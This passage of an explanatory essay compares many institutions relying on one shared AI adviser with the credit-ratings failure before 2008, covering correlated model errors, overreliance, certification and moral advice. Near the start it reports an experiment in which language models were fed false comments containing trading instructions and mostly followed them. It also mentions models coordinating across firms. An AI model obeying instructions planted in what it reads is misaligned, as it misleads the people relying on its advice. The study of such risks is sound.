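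The researchers then had each model read eight false comments in every round, claiming that the signal overstated the stock's value by 25 to 30 percent. The more language models took part, the further the price now strayed from the stock's value. With only language models trading, the gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Haiku traded in the right direction 54 percent of the time and Sonnet 42 percent. When the comments were ordinary and mixed, every model had always traded in the right direction.

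This result resembles the ratings episode in that all the traders relied on the same bad input. Using different models would probably not have helped much if the comments had misled them all. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow instructions. A bank's adviser would rarely read eight unanimous false reports in every round with no contrary evidence. The researchers also ran each version only three times.

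Simulations by the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks) gave a different result. They compared language models with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Some of the reinforcement-learning agents acted together in ways that resembled a bank run, partly because they had learned to avoid actions that had led to losses. The language models were less coordinated and less predictable, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. Even with identical instructions, they often made different assumptions about the market, especially when economic uncertainty was moderate.

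The two sets of results are compatible. The Eurosystem researchers found that language models were less coordinated than another kind of AI, but the language models' errors could still have been correlated. The false comments in the other experiment all pointed in one direction, whereas moderate uncertainty leaves room for several reasonable readings. In a situation like a bank run, the best action also depends on what others will do, and two models with the same information can predict that differently.

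Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so averaging their answers also affects how strongly they appear to correlate. Suppose half the variance in each model's answers is shared with other models and half is random variation between attempts. Single answers from two models then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five answers from each model cuts the random variance to a fifth and raises the correlation to 0.83. Ross and colleagues averaged answers in this way when they compared models, and Spiro used a setting that made answers nearly the same each time. Both methods reveal shared tendencies but hide variation that a user who asks only once would encounter.

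The results are relevant to different stages of a crisis. Bank runs and sudden selling happen in the last stage, when institutions react to one another within days. The more worrying results, from studies of shared errors in exam answers and forecasts, are more relevant to the earlier build-up of positions, when ratings probably did most of their damage.

### How much weight do users give the advice?

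Correlated advice leads to correlated decisions only if institutions follow it. Suppose an institution combines an AI adviser's estimate with its own, giving the AI a weight of w:

final estimate = w × AI estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

If the AI and the institution's staff are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1, and all staff errors are independent, the weight has the following effects.

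| Weight on the AI (w) | Error variance of each institution | Error correlation, same model | Error correlation, different models (correlated at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Institutions that give the AI a weight of 20 percent are as accurate as those that give it 80 percent, but their errors are almost independent, while errors in the 80 percent group are nearly identical. An adviser that is more accurate than the staff should get more weight, which makes it harder for institutions to be accurate individually while keeping their errors independent. Institutions that keep making their own estimates can therefore benefit from a shared adviser without all failing together, but the benefit disappears if their own estimates come to depend on the AI's.

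Spiro looked for such an effect in the Metaculus crowd. He found 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first after 1 February 2023. If forecasters had started to rely on AI, the crowd should have moved toward the models' predictions.

The crowd moved in that direction, but it also moved toward the truth, as forecasters usually do when news arrives. After accounting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant effect of AI. His best estimate was that when a model's forecast was 10 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd rose by an extra 0.23 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.27 points to a rise of 0.73.

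Spiro's test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it could not rule out a small one. Forecasters had only about two months to take up ChatGPT. Spiro also took the AI predictions from models he consulted in 2025, and ChatGPT might have given quite different advice in January 2023. If only a minority of users copied AI answers, they might not have shifted the median that Metaculus publishes. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' answers.

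Spiro also sorted the questions into five subjects, including economics, geopolitics and health, and compared the crowd's average bias in each with the models'. Before ChatGPT, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, so there was no sign that forecasters were becoming more like the models. But with only five subjects, some with fewer than ten questions in the later period, the change could easily be due to chance.

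Spiro suggests that the models had learned the biases from human writing. If so, an AI may repeat people's own opinions back to them with more apparent authority. This is especially worrying for mistakes like the one about housing. A model trained on what lenders, analysts and journalists wrote in 2005 might well have predicted that house prices would keep rising, and a bank that used it to check its own optimism would have gained false confidence.

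### Signs of trust outside forecasting

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) includes a survey of more than 5,000 British consumers. About 26 percent trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, although few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. One in five adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them. Demand was strongest for complex or important choices, such as those about debt, pensions and investments, yet consumers trusted AI more when mistakes would cost less. People may therefore want AI advice most on the choices they find hardest to judge for themselves, as buyers of complicated CDOs wanted ratings.

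Some users are also handing over whole tasks. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, found this kind of automation in 39 percent of task-oriented conversations on its website in August 2025, up from 27 percent in January. A person can delegate a task and still check the result, so neither this figure nor the survey measures whether users have stopped checking.

Cecchetti and colleagues expect good performance to lead to overreliance. Users who see an AI do well in normal times may trust it too much, or trust it with tasks it can't yet do. Buyers trusted ratings with a task they couldn't do when they extended their trust in corporate bond ratings to mortgage CDOs. Too much trust in general is also likely, because the better the adviser, the less reason users have to check any one answer, as in the earlier example of research costs.

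Researchers could test directly whether users keep checking AI advice by giving some staff advice that contains a few deliberate errors and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who worked without AI. The test would need to include a long run of good advice, because vigilance might decline only gradually. Researchers should also record each person's opinion before showing the advice, so that they can distinguish people who checked the answer and agreed from people who just accepted it.

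Overreliance would be harder to detect in moral and policy advice. A forecast about an election or an interest rate eventually proves right or wrong, and Metaculus users can learn from the result. No such result shows whether a hospital divided its beds fairly or a government was right to favor savers over borrowers, so users would have little chance to learn how much to rely on the AI. Evidence from Metaculus users, who constantly receive feedback, is therefore a poor guide to reliance on this kind of advice.

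### From experiments to institutions

The simulated markets leave out most of what made the ratings failure so costly. Ross and colleagues' market had one stock, no lenders who could demand repayment, and no regulators who set capital requirements. It can show that traders with a shared false belief push a price the wrong way, but not whether banks would fail as a result. The models also traded without supervision, which is still rare. In a survey Lagarde cited, only 5 percent of asset managers let AI make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously.

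Institutions could be either less or more prone to shared errors than individual users. A bank can give a model its own data, compare the answers with past losses, and have specialists review them. But it may also ask the model the same kind of question thousands of times, for example about loan applications. Random differences between answers then largely cancel out across its portfolio, while any bias the model shares with other banks' models remains. A person who asks one question is much less exposed to this effect.

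An institution can have staff who are able to check advice and still fail to act on what they find, as happened with the auditors' warning at UBS. Managers may also choose a common adviser to protect themselves from blame, as they may have done with ratings. Metaculus forecasters compete on accuracy and don't have this protection, so institutions could rely on AI more than those forecasters do, even if their staff are equally capable.

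Rules about responsibility could push the other way. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes executives personally accountable for their areas. Mills describes five roles people can have when working with AI, and expects the regime to work well in the first three, up to the point where the AI recommends and the person decides. He sees more strain when people only approve actions the AI has prepared, or watch it act within set limits. But he expects shared models to create correlated risk even when AI only gives recommendations, and warns that precautions by individual firms may no longer be enough. An executive could then meet every personal duty to check the advice and still make the same lending mistake as executives at other banks.

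## Where the comparison with a shared AI adviser holds and where it breaks

Writers on AI use the rating agencies as a precedent both for an AI model that many institutions consult and for a private body that would inspect AI companies and certify their models as safe. Both comparisons draw on the same history, but evidence for one often has little bearing on the other.

### Two uses of the precedent

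Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) at MIT with his research assistant Lily Bailey. They argue that wide use of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could make financial firms more alike and more dependent on one another. Firms could train their models on the same data, choose similar designs, or offer customers similar chatbots that steer them into the same investments. Models at different firms could also learn to coordinate, and business could move to lightly regulated start-ups. According to Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, Gensler and Bailey cite the financial sector's overreliance on the three agencies' ratings of CDOs when they discuss model design.

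Gensler returned to the subject as SEC chair in *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), warning that firms could make similar decisions because they "get the same signal from a base model or data aggregator." He said better rules on how each firm manages its models would not be enough, because such rules mainly address risks to single firms.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) uses the precedent to design a system of certification. A government would set safety goals, license private regulators, and require AI developers to buy oversight from one of them. The paper calls the rating agencies a "cautionary tale" for this plan and draws three lessons. Governments must supervise the private regulators closely, or the regulators may compete by lowering their standards. Governments must also keep a few firms from dominating the market, as Moody's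 and S&P dominate credit ratings. Finally, they must be able to carry out a threat to withdraw a license, which American officials could hardly do to the rating agencies when so many rules and contracts depended on ratings.

Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about a medical-device program in which manufacturers pay a private auditor and regulators in five countries accept its report. Officials audit the auditors, partly by watching them at work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the results.

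In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil thinks such certification would repeat the issuer-pays problem. Developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers, so a lenient certifier would win more business. Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl adds that government approval did not stop the rating agencies from pleasing their clients. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that set standards for verification organizations and create a registry of evaluators. One of the laws' backers acknowledged in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators there still sign contracts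 with the companies they assess.

The AI model corresponds to the rating agency in Gensler and Bailey's comparison, but in the certification debate it corresponds to the mortgage security, and its developer to the issuer. An honest certifier could correctly find that a model would not help anyone build a weapon, yet a hundred banks relying on that model could still misjudge the same loans. A corrupt certifier could also approve a dangerous model that no bank uses. The two problems would be connected if banks took a safety certificate as proof that they did not need to check the model's financial advice.

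### The case for a shared algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) test three objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring, and argue that it is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan had earlier helped prove that two firms can both choose a better algorithm and end up with worse hires.

The most common objection is that a shared algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reject this objection because the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. With a shared algorithm there are six possible rankings, and a given applicant gets no job in two of them. With separate algorithms there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the same applicant gets no job in 12. Without further information about the algorithms, the risk is one third either way. A shared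 algorithm is more dangerous for a particular group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, but separate algorithms can also exclude a group that none of them ranks last.

A study co-written by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, a leading critic of monoculture, found 42 hiring models used by more than one employer. According to Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*, in one in ten positions in the study's data, Black applicants were selected at less than four fifths of the rate for the most selected group. These findings are a reason to worry that one vendor's bias could recur across employers, but they do not show that sharing models left more people without work.

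The objection about agency, people's power to improve their own prospects, has two opposite versions. A shared algorithm may give rejected applicants too little chance to improve their results elsewhere, or it may make it too easy to raise a score without becoming a better candidate. Hedden and Raghavan find that both effects depend on the algorithm's design. Applicants can still improve their results if the algorithm rewards new qualifications, and a trick that raises one score has little effect if the algorithm averages many different scores. Hedden and Raghavan see no compelling reason here to prefer separate algorithms.

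Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 applicants whose quality they could only estimate. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy. But firms did best when they all used the average, or ensemble, of the separate estimates.

Separate algorithms also lead people to try more options. If a good option has an unlucky start, users who share all their information may abandon it permanently. If each group has a 20 percent chance of doing this, and four groups learn separately with independent luck, the chance that all four abandon the option is only 0.16 percent. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups more often gather the evidence needed to identify the better of two options. They add that the advantage shrinks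 if the shared platform experiments or if some users ignore its recommendations.

Hedden and Raghavan's defense of monoculture applies less well to mortgage securities than to hiring. When one firm hires an applicant, the next has to choose someone else, which limits how closely the firms can copy each other. A bank that bought a AAA tranche did not stop the next bank from buying an almost identical one. They acknowledge that markets without this limit are different. They also measure the average quality of decisions, while the danger in banking comes from many institutions making a bad decision at once with borrowed money.

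The ensemble is a better answer, but it needs somebody to keep producing independent judgments for it to average. If banks dismiss their analysts because the ensemble is more accurate, the ensemble receives less and less new information. Hedden and Raghavan see a similar difficulty in hiring, where asking every manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit from information the shared algorithm lacks. They cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. The mortgage market rewarded investors such as John Paulson who looked for new information, but that did not prevent huge losses at Citigroup and UBS.

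The investment industry has also answered Gensler. In Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, Angelo Calvello argues that deep-learning models vary more than the models they replace, because two firms working on the same problem would still choose different data, network designs and training methods. He sees the real monoculture in traditional quantitative investing, where firms apply the same few decades-old formulas to the same kinds of data. He cites the "quant quake" of 2007, when many such funds lost money together.

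Calvello has an interest in this argument because he co-founded a company that invests with deep learning, but the argument is reasonable for firms that build their own models. It applies much less to a bank that licenses a general language model, because the developer has already made most of these choices for every customer. Models from different developers can also make similar mistakes, as the forecasting experiments suggested. Calvello's own example of BlackRock's Aladdin platform counts against his argument. More than 1,000 institutions use Aladdin for some or all of their investment work, and BlackRock has added AI assistants. A platform like this could lead many firms to use the same model without comparing it with another.

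### Six features compared

The table compares how institutions used ratings before 2008 with how a bank might use a general AI adviser today. It leaves out the certification of AI developers.

| Feature | Credit ratings | Shared AI adviser | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Rules tied capital and permitted holdings to ratings | Institutions mostly choose whether to use it | Breaks, for now |
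| Who pays | The seller of the security | Usually the institution that wants advice | Breaks for banks, may hold for brokers' chatbots |
| Form of the answer | One public grade for everyone | Answers vary with the question and data | Breaks |
| Amplification | Thin capital, short-term debt and rating cutoffs | The same borrowing, but unknown cutoffs | Holds for borrowing, unknown for cutoffs |
| Revisions | Public downgrades of existing securities | Model updates that affect later answers | Unknown |
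| Liability | Agencies had strong legal protection in the United States | Banks answer for their decisions, but providers' liability is unsettled | Unknown |

The clearest difference is legal. Before 2008, a bank could hold less capital against a AAA security even if it distrusted the rating, whereas a bank that distrusts an AI adviser can usually ignore it without a regulatory penalty. According to the buyer-demand explanation, this capital relief was the main reason institutions used ratings they did not believe, and institutions sharing an AI adviser usually have no equivalent reason.

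The difference may not last. Ratings, too, were only an optional aid when the Comptroller first mentioned them in 1936. Officials also tend to return to a familiar measure when they have to act quickly. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve's rules for one corporate bond program referred to the recognized agencies' ratings, as the Progressive Policy Institute pointed out, although Congress had tried to reduce such references a decade earlier. AI could also enter capital rules indirectly. If a large bank used an AI model to estimate default rates and its supervisor accepted the estimates, those estimates would help set the bank's capital requirement. The bank would then have a reason to prefer a model that gave low estimates, much as German banks gained from such estimates under Basel II.

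Payment differs too. Sellers of mortgage securities paid the rating agencies, but a bank normally pays for its own AI model, so the provider lacks the agencies' motive to favor the seller. However, a trader who hopes to buy a security could rephrase the question until the model gives a favorable answer, and nobody else would see the earlier answers. Brokers' chatbots are closer to the old arrangement, because the broker pays for the chatbot that advises the customer and may earn more from some recommendations than from others. As SEC chair, Gensler proposed rules on such conflicts of interest.

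The variation in an AI model's answers is less clearly an advantage over credit ratings. A AAA grade was the same for every reader, whereas an AI model's answer depends on the wording of the question, the documents supplied with it and some chance. Hedden and Raghavan note that even one hiring algorithm can rank an applicant differently for different firms. Institutions sharing a model may therefore get less uniform answers, but those answers can still contain the same error.

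Suppose a hundred banks ask the same model how much a product is likely to lose, and each buys if the answer is below 5 percent. The correct figure is 8 percent, but the model's answers average 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. About 84 banks buy the product. Without this shared error, almost none would. Even if the standard deviation were 3 points, about 63 would buy, compared with 16 without the shared error.

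Varied answers are also harder to check afterwards. The agencies published their ratings, so outsiders could compare each letter grade with decades of defaults. A bank's questions to an AI model are normally private, and another bank's questions may differ too much for a fair comparison. A regulator might see that many banks had bought the same product and still not know that advice from one model had encouraged them to buy it.

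Borrowing would make a shared error as dangerous now as it did before 2008. A policy note by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examines how features of AI, such as model uniformity and excessive trust, interact with older sources of risk, including leverage, common exposures and funding that lenders can withdraw quickly. The same wrong advice can therefore do much more damage to some institutions than to others. Fifty museums that all overestimate ticket sales by 5 percent have a bad year, but fifty banks with thin capital could fail if they all overestimated the value of their assets by the same percentage.

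It is harder to say whether an AI adviser would create cutoffs like the one between BBB− and junk. An answer in ordinary prose doesn't trigger any action by itself. But a bank that turns thousands of answers into scores needs a cutoff for refusing a loan or selling a bond, and banks with the same model might choose similar cutoffs. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists correlated positions and faster, more volatile markets under stress among the common concerns about AI in finance. Outsiders can't easily tell how many banks use such scores.

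Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) suggests that requiring institutions to hold more capital when they use AI tools might be the simplest response. The extra capital could limit the damage from a mistake in any model, even if nobody knew where the mistake was. But a flat requirement would also penalize a bank that used AI carefully and reward one that went back to worse methods.

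When Moody's downgraded a security, every holder had a lower-rated asset that day. An update to a shared AI model has no effect until someone consults the model, so how closely it resembles a downgrade depends on when institutions do so. Suppose many banks make one-year loans to property companies, and an update makes the model rate these borrowers as riskier. If the loans come due evenly through the year and the banks consult the model only at renewal, the update will affect about 8 percent of the loans in the first month. If every bank instead reassesses its whole portfolio on the night of the update, the effect could be like that of a mass downgrade.

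The opposite danger is that old mistakes remain. The agencies left old grades in place after improving their models, but they knew which securities carried those grades. An AI provider that discovers an error may not know which past decisions it affected, and a bank may have kept the final recommendation without the question and data that produced it. Good records would help, but record-keeping probably differs a great deal between banks.

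Liability rules have given rating agencies unusual protection. Clark and Hadfield describe how the SEC shielded recognized agencies from some lawsuits and how American courts treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Congress removed some of the agencies' legal protection in 2010, but the SEC then effectively restored it. The Australian councils won their case against S&P, which shows that courts elsewhere could reach a different result.

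A bank cannot easily blame an AI model for its own bad loan, particularly where executives are personally responsible for lending. It is much less clear when the provider should also pay. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) rejects applying strict liability for financial gatekeepers directly to bodies that check AI, but that argument is about certification and does not settle what a provider owes a bank for bad advice.

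Even clear liability might be a weak deterrent when many institutions share an adviser. If one error costs each of a hundred banks $1 billion, the provider faces $100 billion in claims. Weil notes that liability has little effect once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Insurance helps only if the insurer has enough capital to pay all the claims at once. AIG, for example, could not meet the demands of the banks it had protected against losses on CDOs.

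### A bank and its supervisor ask the same model

The precedent is most useful when the institution that makes a decision and the one that checks it use the same source. Before 2008, a bank might buy a AAA tranche because of its rating, and the bank's capital requirement for that tranche was then based on the same rating. If a $100 million holding lost 5 percent of its value, the usual $8 million of capital would have covered the loss, but the $1.6 million required for a AAA tranche would not. The same wrong rating would have led the bank to make a bad purchase and its supervisor to require too little capital against it.

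An AI adviser could repeat this even if no rule mentions the adviser. Suppose a bank wants to lend to small suppliers against their expected sales, and asks an AI model how much these loans could lose in a recession. The model estimates 2 percent because it does not account for the fact that many of the suppliers sell to the same few manufacturers and would lose their customers together. The bank sets aside $2 million for every $100 million of loans. Its supervisor sends the proposal to the same model and asks whether 2 percent is reasonable. The model's answer has the same omission and supports the estimate. A recession then follows, and the bank loses 5 percent of the loans.

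To see how much protection the supervisor has lost, suppose banks consider 1,000 new products, of which 100 are dangerous. The model flags 90 of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. The banks drop those 90, so the supervisor receives 910 proposals, 10 of them dangerous.

| How the supervisor checks the 910 proposals | Dangerous products approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same answers | 10 |
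| Different model, equally accurate, errors correlated at 0.6 | 6.4 on average |
| Independent staff who miss 40% of dangerous products | 4 on average |
| Independent check as accurate as the model | 1 on average |

The staff miss dangerous products four times as often as the model does, but they stop six of the ten that the model missed and would miss again on a second check. A supervisor who compared only accuracy would replace the staff with the model and lose most of the benefit of a second check.

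The supervisor would also become too confident. After the same model has approved a product twice, the chance that the product is dangerous is still 10 in 910, or 1.1 percent. A supervisor who mistook the second approval for an equally accurate independent one would put the chance at about 0.11 percent, ten times too low. This error could go unnoticed under the rules Gensler criticized, because the bank and the supervisor might each have tested the model properly without asking which model the other used.

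Product designers can make the problem worse if they have access to the same AI model as the bank, just as CDO underwriters could use the agencies' software. If the model wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous designs, and its errors on different versions are independent, a designer who tries ten versions of a dangerous product has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The designer then submits only that version, which would pass both the bank's check and the supervisor's. This can happen even if the designer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It is a stronger case of gaming than the ones Hedden and Raghavan consider, because it affects the bank and its supervisor at the same time.

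Unlike a letter grade, an AI adviser can argue against the proposal, list the ways the loans could fail together, or explain which assumptions matter most when the supervisor asks. These questions might reveal that the suppliers share customers, but they would be less useful if nothing in the model's training or the bank's documents made that connection.

Supervisors can also run checks that don't require them to judge the product. Because they see the holdings of many banks, they can notice when all of them are expanding the same kind of loan and ask what would happen if those loans lost 10 percent of their value. Axios mentions another possible safeguard, a "sniff test" that compares AI results with those of a simpler, more explainable model. The simpler model may be less accurate, but it is useful if it makes different mistakes.

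### Advice that no outcome corrects

The bank in the example would eventually find out that its estimate was wrong, because the borrowers would stop paying. Defaults also exposed the errors in ratings, too late to prevent the losses but regardless of what the agencies, the banks or their supervisors believed. Moral and policy advice often has no comparable test that is independent of people's beliefs.

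Suppose a health authority can afford only one of two treatments. Treatment A would give 100 patients one extra year of life each, and treatment B would give 10 severely ill patients eight extra years each. An AI adviser recommends A because it adds 100 years in total and B adds only 80. The recommendation rests on a forecast of how well the treatments work and on a value judgment that every extra year counts equally. B becomes the better choice if the authority values a year gained by a severely ill patient at more than 1.25 times a year gained by other patients.

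Patient records can correct the forecasts. If treatment A adds only 70 years, the authority learns that it should have chosen B even if every year counts equally. But if both forecasts prove accurate, no record can show whether the severely ill should have had more weight, so the authority could follow the policy for decades, even with excellent data, without seeing anything comparable to a default.

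Institutions can't recover from a shared mistake about moral weights by observing which choices work. In Hedden and Raghavan's model of exploration, people observe the reward from each option they try, so a group that keeps using a neglected option can show everyone else that it works. Health authorities could likewise try different treatments and compare survival, but they could not observe whether they had chosen the right moral weight. Averaging several advisers' weights has a similar limit, because agreement may reflect either a correct understanding of the question or a shared bias, and there is no record of correct answers to check against.

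Overseers may also judge the advice by standards that the adviser helped them form. The health authority might ask the AI model to draft principles for allocating care, adopt them with some changes, and use them to train its ethics committee. A few years later, the committee reviews the model's recommendations against those principles and finds that they comply. Even if the members were careful and sincere, their agreement is weak evidence that the recommendations are right.

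Ratings had a milder version of this problem. Regulators asked whether a bond was "investment grade," but the agencies largely decided what that meant. A security could therefore meet the official standard because of the same opinion the standard was supposed to check. Defaults could still show that the opinion was wrong. In the ethics committee's case, the adviser may influence both the decision and the standard, and there may never be a later event that shows either was wrong.

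Value judgments do face other tests. Patients complain, judges review decisions, journalists investigate, and voters can replace a government whose priorities they reject. A shared adviser might make some of these tests easier to carry out. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination can be easier to find when one algorithm makes the decisions, because the results can be traced directly to it. If fifty health authorities openly give every year of life the same weight, people can object to that rule much more easily than to fifty different unwritten ones. A common rule also treats similar patients alike wherever they live, which many people would consider fair.

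These advantages depend on the authorities publishing the judgment and on critics forming their own views. If patients, judges and journalists also ask the same model what a fair policy would be, they may raise fewer objections, and officials could mistake this for informed agreement. Nobody yet knows how strongly AI advice would shape these groups' views.

An authority could keep a record of the principles it used before adopting an AI adviser and compare them with its current ones. If the new principles gave less weight to severe illness, the comparison would reveal the change, but not whether it was an improvement. The adviser might have pointed out a real inconsistency in the old principles, or repeated one narrow view until the staff accepted it. To find out which happened, reviewers would have to judge the reasons for the change themselves, without first asking the adviser which set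 of principles was better.
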